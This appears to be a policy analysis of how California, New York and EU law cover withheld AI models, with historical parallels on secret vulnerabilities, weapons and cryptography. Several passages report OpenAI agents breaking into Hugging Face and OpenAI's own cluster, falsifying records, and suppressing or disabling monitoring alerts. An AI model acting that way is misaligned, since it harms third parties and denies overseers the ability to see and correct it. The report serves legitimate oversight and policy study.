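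Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and how they protect the weights of unreleased models. They must also follow it, which turns some company promises into legal duties. However, each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework also does not have to include the company's most demanding promises. Anthropic, for example, keeps its compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

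The duty most relevant to withheld models requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for developers' disclosures and simply requires them to explain whether and how they manage such risks. A developer could therefore do a thin assessment and submit a thin summary without breaking the law.

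Only officials with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The law allows the state to pass accident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature or the federal government, but that provision does not cover the summaries. This secrecy makes it safer for a company to be frank, but it also leaves very few people able to notice when a company has not been.

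SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

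If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection is strong, but it covers a narrow group and does not extend to speaking to a reporter, as the sources in the November 2026 dispute did. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53's protections do not mention contractors, such as those who used Anthropic's unfiltered models.

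### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, but the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

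The law's definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers stolen weights and loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured. If a thief copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft under this law unless it led to physical harm.

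The remaining category, which doesn't require an injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July agents come closest to meeting this definition, because METR found small falsifications in some of their records and the test was meant to elicit hacking rather than deception. But someone would still have had to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

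California had considered a broader law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the earlier one. A lower threshold would have put the breach on record, but it would probably not have produced a faster warning. The long delay came before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and a deadline that starts at discovery does little to shorten that delay.

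### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then replaced most of its text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. As of its November check, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still gave an effective date of 1 January 2027, so the act imposes no duties yet.

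The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions of deployment and critical safety incidents almost word for word, so the Hugging Face breach would presumably have fallen below New York's threshold too. New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, at 72 hours, and starts once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to delay its report by putting off a conclusion about whether there was an incident.

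New York also gives its regulator more power. A developer there needs approval from a new office in the Department of Financial Services to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas a developer in California only has to tell the state which schedule it has chosen. The New York office can also share the summaries with other government bodies, make rules, and consider additional reporting requirements. However, the act has no whistleblower protection of its own, and it applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

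| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models; fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Does it cover purely internal use? | Probably, if the use is in the EU; untested | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers with a link to New York |
| What triggers the duty? | Placing a model on the market, or putting a system built on it into service | An assessment of risk from internal use; a critical safety incident | Same as California |
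| What must the developer report? | Its safety framework and serious incidents; arguably a Model Report | Summaries of internal-use risk; critical safety incidents | Same as California, plus a statement identifying the company |
| To whom, and how soon? | AI Office; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Office of Emergency Services; summaries quarterly or on the developer's schedule; incidents within 15 days | Office in the Department of Financial Services; summaries quarterly or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours |
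| Who verifies it? | The AI Office can request documents and evaluate models | No routine check | No routine check |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both states also have the 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life. The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum is $1 million per violation (0.002 percent of revenue), while the EU's is $1.5 billion (3 percent). A California penalty might embarrass a company that depends on public trust, but the amount would hardly affect its decisions about a valuable internal model.

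### Three gaps, a year later

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how these laws treat internal models: their scope is unclear, their assessments are fixed in time, and regulators cannot see what companies have. Later developments have narrowed some of these gaps but have not closed any.

The word "extensively" is the clearest example of unclear scope. Both state laws require a developer's framework to explain how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively inside the company, but neither defines the term. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers can submit their reports, repeats the statute without defining the term. New York's office could define it through its new rulemaking power. Kwon and Casper suggest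 looking at what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure. They also consider a limit on the total computing power used to run it. Such a limit would be easier to verify, but the amount of work a model does is not a reliable measure of how dangerous that work is.

Fixed assessments can miss gradual change. Suppose Halden assesses a model in January, then spends February fine-tuning it on company code and connecting it to new tools. Halden decides what counts as a substantial modification, and each change may look minor to it even if the model is far more capable by March. A quarterly summary can also be too slow for new models. Anthropic's Models 3 and 4, for example, both finished training between August and October 2026. The EU's Code handles this better because more computing power or new tools can require a new assessment, but the developer still judges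 whether the change matters.

The most serious of these weaknesses is the regulators' lack of information, since regulators cannot enforce the other rules on models they have never heard of. New York's amended law requires large developers to file a statement every two years with their names, addresses, owners and contacts. As the statute stands, a company with ten undisclosed models could file the same statement as a company with none, though the office may ask for more information. EU law goes further by requiring a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider knows that the model will meet it. But a company that has never put anything on the market or into service could argue that it is not yet a "provider".

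Nobody independently checks the summaries that California receives. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills in September on audits and independent assessments of AI systems. Common standards would make an audit of an internal model more useful, but they don't by themselves require a company to undergo one.

OpenAI has asked for a change that would address part of the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential data. The July breach closely fits that description. OpenAI had already tightened its own monitoring by then, so the rule would burden it less than a competitor that had not,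 but this is not a reason to reject the proposal.

In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long study of SB 53. The study defends the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. But it also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Evaluation capacity matters more for withheld models, because a model can become dangerous long before it causes an incident.

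### Filings and enforcement so far

The public cannot tell how many internal-use summaries California has received or judge their quality. The state's first annual report, due from January 2027, will contain anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but the law does not require it to cover the summaries. New York's first report is due a year later. There are no publicly known penalties under SB 53 or EU fines over an internal model.

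The first major enforcement case over an unreleased model instead relies on older, more general law that does not depend on a sale or release. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the claims are public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large, and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

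The remedies could also be stronger than SB 53's. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether testing a model badly can be a public nuisance, so the suit shows only that a state can bring such a claim.

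The suit also suggests that officials can learn little even after they start asking. Bonta had opened an investigation and served a subpoena in September. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as describing the company's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages about selected incidents. This is the state's account, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. But if even the answers to a subpoena are in dispute, a confidential summary that the company writes on its own schedule seems unlikely to reveal much that it wants to keep quiet.

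According to the Associated Press, Bonta said OpenAI had reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report this as a critical safety incident if the agents did it deceptively and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

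Fifteen states have also demanded answers from OpenAI about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but the main model in the attack was an unreleased prototype. The officials knew about that prototype only because its agents had attacked another company, which detected the intrusion and disclosed it. The same agents also attacked OpenAI's own research cluster, but that attack gave no outsider a similar reason to investigate.

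## How have states handled capabilities they studied or held but did not use?

Governments withheld capabilities long before AI companies did. They have kept software flaws secret, built biological weapons and then renounced them, stopped short of building a nuclear bomb, and classified mathematics that outsiders later discovered. Enough of the record is now public to show how long these secrets lasted and whether anyone could verify a promise to stop. Autonomous weapons are a newer case, in which states might agree to restrict AI itself.

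### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Intelligence agencies collect zero-days to use for spying. But a flaw that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry also exposes American hospitals that run the same software. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US officials weigh these interests, or "equities", and decide whether to tell the software's maker about each flaw. The process took shape under the Obama administration. The Trump administration published its charter on 15 November 2017, amid concern that attackers had widely used lost American hacking tools, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

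The U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosing a security flaw the default unless the government has "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. An agency that obtains a new flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat and notifies the other participating agencies within one business day. Those agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the first agency's recommendation. If they disagree, specialists from the agencies have seven more business days to settle it. The Equities Review Board then decides, by majority vote if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year, the board must reconsider every flaw it has decided not to disclose.

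The board's ten members are the departments of Defense (which includes the NSA), Justice (which includes the FBI), State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the CIA, and the offices that coordinate the intelligence agencies and the federal budget. Agencies that gain from keeping a flaw secret therefore have to argue with departments responsible for the banks or power plants it endangers, though nobody from outside government takes part. The members consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. They weigh these factors against the intelligence the flaw could yield, whether there is another way to reach the same target, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the government's knowledge of the flaw became public. The charter doesn't assign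 weights to these criteria, so two boards could both follow it and reach different decisions.

Some flaws may never reach the board, because sensitive operations and agreements with foreign partners can limit the process. An agency that buys or borrows a flaw on condition of secrecy may therefore be able to keep it without a vote. Kenway and Garcia (2021), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, judged that the process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust. The published figures do little to resolve these concerns. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. In 2025, the journalist Kim Zetter reported the first official count, which showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. It had already considered ten of them in earlier years, which suggests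 that the yearly reconsideration has some effect. The government still has not revealed how many flaws it kept.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes Chinese rules, in force since September 2021, that require companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a repair exists, or share them with any overseas organisation except the maker. Unlike the American process, which covers flaws the government already has, China's rules give the government access to flaws that other people found. This would provide a steady supply of unrepaired flaws if the state chose to use them.

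ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, a podcast with a guest who advises Anthropic, describes Project Glasswing as an attempt to build a private-sector version of the equities process. The main difference is who decides. On the government's board, the Energy Department can vote against the NSA, whereas nobody at an AI company has the job of voting on behalf of water utilities. A government can also disclose one flaw and keep another secret. A company that releases a model gives the public all of the model's ability to find flaws at once, unless the company blocks that ability and the block holds.

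### How long does a flaw stay secret?

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on how soon somebody else will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, draws on data from 2002 to 2016 about more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that use a flaw to attack. A private group that the study calls BUSBY supplied the data. The public still did not know about more than half of the flaws.

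Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery. A quarter lasted about a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the kind of software reliably predicted which exploits would last, though the dataset may have been too small to reveal a pattern. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stockpile in a typical year, less than 1 percent over 90 days, and 40 percent over the full 14 years.

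The risk that outsiders will find a flaw, 5.7 percent a year for each one, grows with the number of flaws held and the time they are held. If discoveries are independent, the chance that outsiders find at least one of 20 flaws within a year is 1 − 0.943²⁰, or about 69 percent. The chance that they find a single flaw within ten years is 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or about 44 percent.

Ablon and Bogart thought their results could support either keeping software flaws secret or disclosing them. If flaws are so common that an attacker can always find another, disclosing one protects people only modestly. If flaws are scarce and very hard to find, an adversary is unlikely to find the same one. A government could justify secrecy in either case. But the chance of rediscovery is not zero, and someone who considers the possible damage severe enough could still conclude that the government should disclose every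 flaw immediately.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's dataset was small and perhaps unusual. RAND also measured how often flaws became public, while critics of stockpiling worry more about foreign spies who find a flaw and keep it secret. Another study from the same year, *Taking Stock* by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws and found that researchers had independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them at least twice within a year. Many of those were in browsers and phones, where large numbers of people look for flaws to earn rewards, so the higher rate doesn't refute RAND's, but it suggests that a flaw in popular software stays secret for less time than the average implies.

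### EternalBlue

Exploits that a government keeps secret can also be stolen. EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, and the agency reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting around a third of NHS trusts in England. In June, the NotPetya malware used the same exploit and caused more than $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate.

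WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch became available, so the NSA's late warning protected those who had installed it. An earlier warning would have given everyone else more time to do so.

The Shadow Brokers may not have been the first to obtain the NSA's methods. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used variants of some of the stolen tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack. If so, the agency revealed its methods by using them. Outsiders who can see a withheld AI model's outputs can similarly use distillation to reproduce some of its capabilities.

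Stolen model weights would be harder to deal with than a stolen exploit. Microsoft could issue a patch that closed the hole EternalBlue used, protecting every computer that installed it. No such fix exists for a copied model, which would keep working and could go on finding unpatched flaws.

### What AI has done to rediscovery

RAND's figures come from a time when finding a serious flaw took scarce human skill. In April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone get goods from an online store for free, and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* also describes a Linux flaw that its finder had agreed to keep secret for five days while Linux distributions prepared fixes. Others had independently found the same class of flaw and published it within hours.

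Controlled tests suggest that these were not isolated cases. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gives models the source files containing real flaws that AI had found earlier, and counts a success only if a model identifies the same flaw. It reports that models could rediscover most of the flaws, but only over several runs. Using different models helped, because the flaws they missed only partly overlapped. Since the models received the right files, this result probably overstates how often an attacker would find a particular secret flaw. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found three of six flaws linked to Mythos.

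According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's ability to find and repair software flaws, public records also show that people reported severe flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025, counting only flaws whose age was known. People with no earlier credit for finding a flaw received 70 percent of the credits in 2026. The records rarely list the tool used, so AI's share of the increase is uncertain. But the increase matters because long-lived flaws in old code make a stockpile valuable. If the yearly rediscovery rate were five times RAND's figure, a hypothetical 28.5 percent, outsiders would find half of a stockpile in about two years rather than about twelve.

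Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the US must change its process for keeping flaws secret because people are finding so many with AI. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Reviewing each secret flaw once a year looks especially outdated if ten strangers can find the same flaw within weeks. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days, will cut the time it gives software makers to fix a flaw before publishing it to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). Makers may struggle to keep up, since the median time to a repair had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016 in the advisories that *SoK* sampled from another disclosure programme.

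Withheld models have given their holders an advantage for much less time than withheld flaws have. *SoK* reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, appeared four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, against 14 percent for Mythos Preview. Across twelve security benchmarks, open models trailed closed ones by about eight months. A state that kept a flaw secret in 2010 could plan on using it for years, but a developer that withholds a hacking ability today should probably plan on others having it within a year.

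### The biological weapons review of 1969

A state usually has to give other states proof when it renounces a weapon, but seldom when it keeps a flaw. By 1969, the United States had a working biological arsenal. It had produced several agents, including those that cause anthrax and tularaemia, and had tested clouds of bacteria on caged animals in the Pacific. In May of that year, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, ordered a secret review of chemical and biological weapons policy, the first thorough one in more than fifteen years.

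Officials from the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's scientific staff set out options for the American biological weapons program that ranged from a full arsenal to purely defensive research. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) explains why they lost. Nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and germs worked slowly and depended on the weather. American research also risked showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence. He extended the ban to toxins the following February, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

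Nixon's 1969 promise to give up biological weapons did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. The United States lost relatively little because it still had a nuclear arsenal. An AI company that gave up its strongest model would have no comparable substitute, so Nixon's decision is a poor guide to what a company would do alone. The proliferation argument applies better to AI, because a developer that demonstrates a dangerous ability shows others that it is worth pursuing, even if the developer never releases it.

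Nixon's order still permitted research into offensive uses of biological agents where defenders needed it, so the line between offence and defence was blurred from the start. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, despite the president's order to destroy such stocks. The amount was small enough for a laboratory to store without senior officials noticing, and a copy of a model's weights would be even easier to overlook.

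### A treaty without inspectors

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. It doesn't ban research as such, and it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

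The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments suspected otherwise but had no proof. They learned the programme's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

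Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, which weakens the hope that a large secret project will always leak because too many people know about it. But its staff could not travel freely and risked severe punishment for talking, while AI researchers at American companies change employers and call reporters. There is therefore much stronger reason to expect leaks from those companies than from a government laboratory that can classify its work and prosecute those who reveal it.

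The ban on biological weapons was hard to verify because the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. AI companies raise a similar objection when they limit what reviewers may see or publish.

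Training a frontier model is harder to hide than growing bacteria because of the chips and electricity it needs. An inspector who can count the chips may be able to establish that no very large training run is taking place. But the same chips can train a harmless model or serve customers, so counting them doesn't reveal what a finished model can do. It is also harder to prove that a model has been destroyed than a biological weapon. Observers can watch soldiers burn a stock of anthrax, and although hidden stocks may remain, making more takes time and equipment. If a company deletes a model in front of observers, a single forgotten copy is enough to restore the whole capability.

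### Sweden's nuclear option

Sweden never built a nuclear bomb, but for more than two decades it worked to acquire the knowledge and materials to build one. Within weeks of Hiroshima, the military asked its research institute, FOA, to study nuclear weapons. The state also helped found a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop civilian nuclear power. The early plan favoured reactors that ran on natural uranium, which Sweden could mine itself. These reactors could also produce plutonium for weapons, so civilian policy kept the military option open without anyone having to announce it.

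By the late 1950s, Sweden's military leadership wanted nuclear weapons and the governing Social Democrats were divided over them. In 1958 the defence research institute, FOA, proposed two research programmes, one on protecting the country from nuclear attack and one on designing a weapon. Prime Minister Tage Erlander's government approved only the protection programme. This avoided a split in his party and preserved what Swedish politicians called "freedom of action".

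The two programmes overlapped, because estimating the damage a bomb would do requires understanding how bombs work. The historian Thomas Jonter's *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001) traces five technical studies of how to produce a weapon, made between 1948 and 1965, that together brought Sweden closer to being able to build one. In 1985 an engineering newspaper revealed that related research had continued until 1972. A government inquiry then concluded that FOA had stayed within its instructions, which were loose enough that the newspaper's account could also be right.

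Cost and dependence on American nuclear supplies did much to end Sweden's nuclear weapons project. A bomb would have taken funds from aircraft and other conventional arms, and the women's wing of the Social Democrats campaigned against it. The United States offered reactor technology and cheap enriched uranium on condition that Sweden used them peacefully, which made producing plutonium domestically less attractive. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons-related work in 1972. In 2012, it sent about three kilograms of leftover plutonium to the United States.

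Like Sweden's protection research, research on dangerous AI capabilities may honestly be called defensive and still leave the offensive option open. If tests on a helpful-only model show that it could help someone build a weapon, the developer knows how to produce the dangerous version. It would therefore help to ask what remains after the tests and who may use it, whether that is an unfiltered model, a set of effective prompts or the knowledge of staff who could repeat the tests.

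Sweden, however, would have needed years to make enough plutonium and test a design, which gave politicians time to reconsider and foreign intelligence services time to notice. A company that has shelved a finished model can start running it the same day. A closer parallel to Sweden is a developer that has the chips, data and smaller experiments for a dangerous model but hasn't trained it. Suppliers can also influence the outcome in that case, because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

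### Cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armed forces spent heavily on distributing keys safely. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that the receiver could in principle publish the key for encoding and keep secret only what was needed for decoding. He couldn't find a practical way to do it, but Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found one in 1973.

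Cocks's method relied on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. In a small example of the version now in public use, the receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11, publishes their product, 33, and the encoding number 3, and keeps the decoding number 7 secret. To send the number 4, anyone can calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The receiver calculates 31⁷ and divides by 33 to get the remainder 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the 7, so real systems use primes with hundreds of digits.

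GCHQ classified the work and made little use of it, partly because computers were still too slow. Researchers in the United States then made the same discoveries independently.

| Idea | In secret | In public | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 to 7 years |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 3 to 4 years |
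| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | IBM, by 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

GCHQ revealed its part in inventing public-key cryptography in December 1997, a few weeks after the death of James Ellis, who had first proposed the idea there. By then, versions developed publicly by others protected online payments around the world. By keeping its work secret, GCHQ had lost the credit and any influence over how others used the idea, and had delayed its spread very little.

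The last row of the table shows that an idea can stay secret much longer. IBM's researchers discovered how to attack a cipher by tracking how small changes in a message affect the coded result. They strengthened the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for US government and business use, against this attack and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. It probably helped that few academics were studying such attacks in the 1970s. Everyone who used the standard benefited from the discovery without knowing about it. A company can similarly benefit the public by using a withheld model to repair widely used software, as long as the repairs reach users.

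AI developers are closer to GCHQ's position than to IBM's, because several well-funded rivals are looking for the same advances. They also help those rivals more than GCHQ did. GCHQ published nothing, so Diffie and Hellman did not know that a solution existed, but the announcement of Mythos and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed competitors where to invest. Such publicity also warns defenders and governments, so a developer must give up some secrecy to warn them.

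Rediscovering a modern AI capability, however, also requires hardware. Cocks needed only pencil and paper, but a rival that learns how Anthropic trained a model still needs chips to train its own. This is probably why hardware controls can slow the spread of frontier models, while classifying a few pages of mathematics did little to slow public-key cryptography.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's main rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 and was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must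 review many such systems before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The first of those reviews comes earlier than almost anything in the AI laws of California or New York. The weakness is that the department reviews itself and can rewrite the rules. On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires yearly reviews, the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. It is unclear whether the department has adopted a new version.

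Regular revision makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but some in Congress worried about the direction of this revision. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks to American and allied forces if it shortened testing or limited human judgment. Hegseth had taken a step in the same direction in January, when he told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

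The department is also building an organisation to use the technology, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials set near-term deadlines for it two months later. The United States is preparing to use these weapons while it decides how to limit them, whereas Sweden's politicians tried to keep an option open without committing to it.

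International rules on autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, agreed in Geneva to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

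The group of government experts that will draft the text can recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes it as urging a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block the result. The states with the most advanced weapons therefore have strong influence over which ones they may keep.

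Checking compliance may be even harder than it was for biological weapons. Software can make one drone wait for an operator's approval and let an otherwise identical drone attack by itself, so an inspector who examines only the hardware cannot tell them apart. A state could use the supervised version in peacetime and install the autonomous one when a war begins. Much can also depend on the software around a single set of AI model weights, as is already the case with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

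A rule about use would be easier to enforce than one about possession, because an attack leaves wreckage, records and witnesses. But investigators might still struggle to establish whether a person or a program chose the target unless states agreed to preserve the weapon's logs.

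## How have secret and conditional assessments shaped norms and policy?

Private judgements about AI capabilities have led to public policy in two ways. First, companies publicly promised extra safeguards if their models reached certain capabilities, and lawmakers later adopted the same conditional format. Second, Anthropic privately told officials what an unreleased model could do, and the US government later acted partly on evidence it has not published.

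### From company promises to law

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels by ability and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. OpenAI followed in December with a draft of its Preparedness Framework. Under that draft, OpenAI would not deploy a model that still rated "high" for risk after safeguards, and would stop developing one that rated "critical". These "if-then" promises appealed to people who disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous, because a sceptic could accept a rule that would restrict nothing until a test showed the danger.

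In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable without adequate safeguards and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The signatories included Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, so the norm reached beyond the American companies that had started it. Companies could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but they were supposed to share more with trusted parties such as their own governments.

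The EU's 2025 Code of Practice kept the promise to stop if risks are too high, allowing signatories to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by their own standard. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that neither the AI Act nor the guidance on complying with it specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction.

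California's SB 53 holds large developers to the frameworks they write for themselves, but sets no capability level at which development or release must stop. Just Security notes that neither California nor New York lets regulators halt a deployment or requires substantive safeguards.

| Text | Who sets the threshold | What follows if safeguards are inadequate | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
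| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Anthropic | A pause in training | Anthropic |
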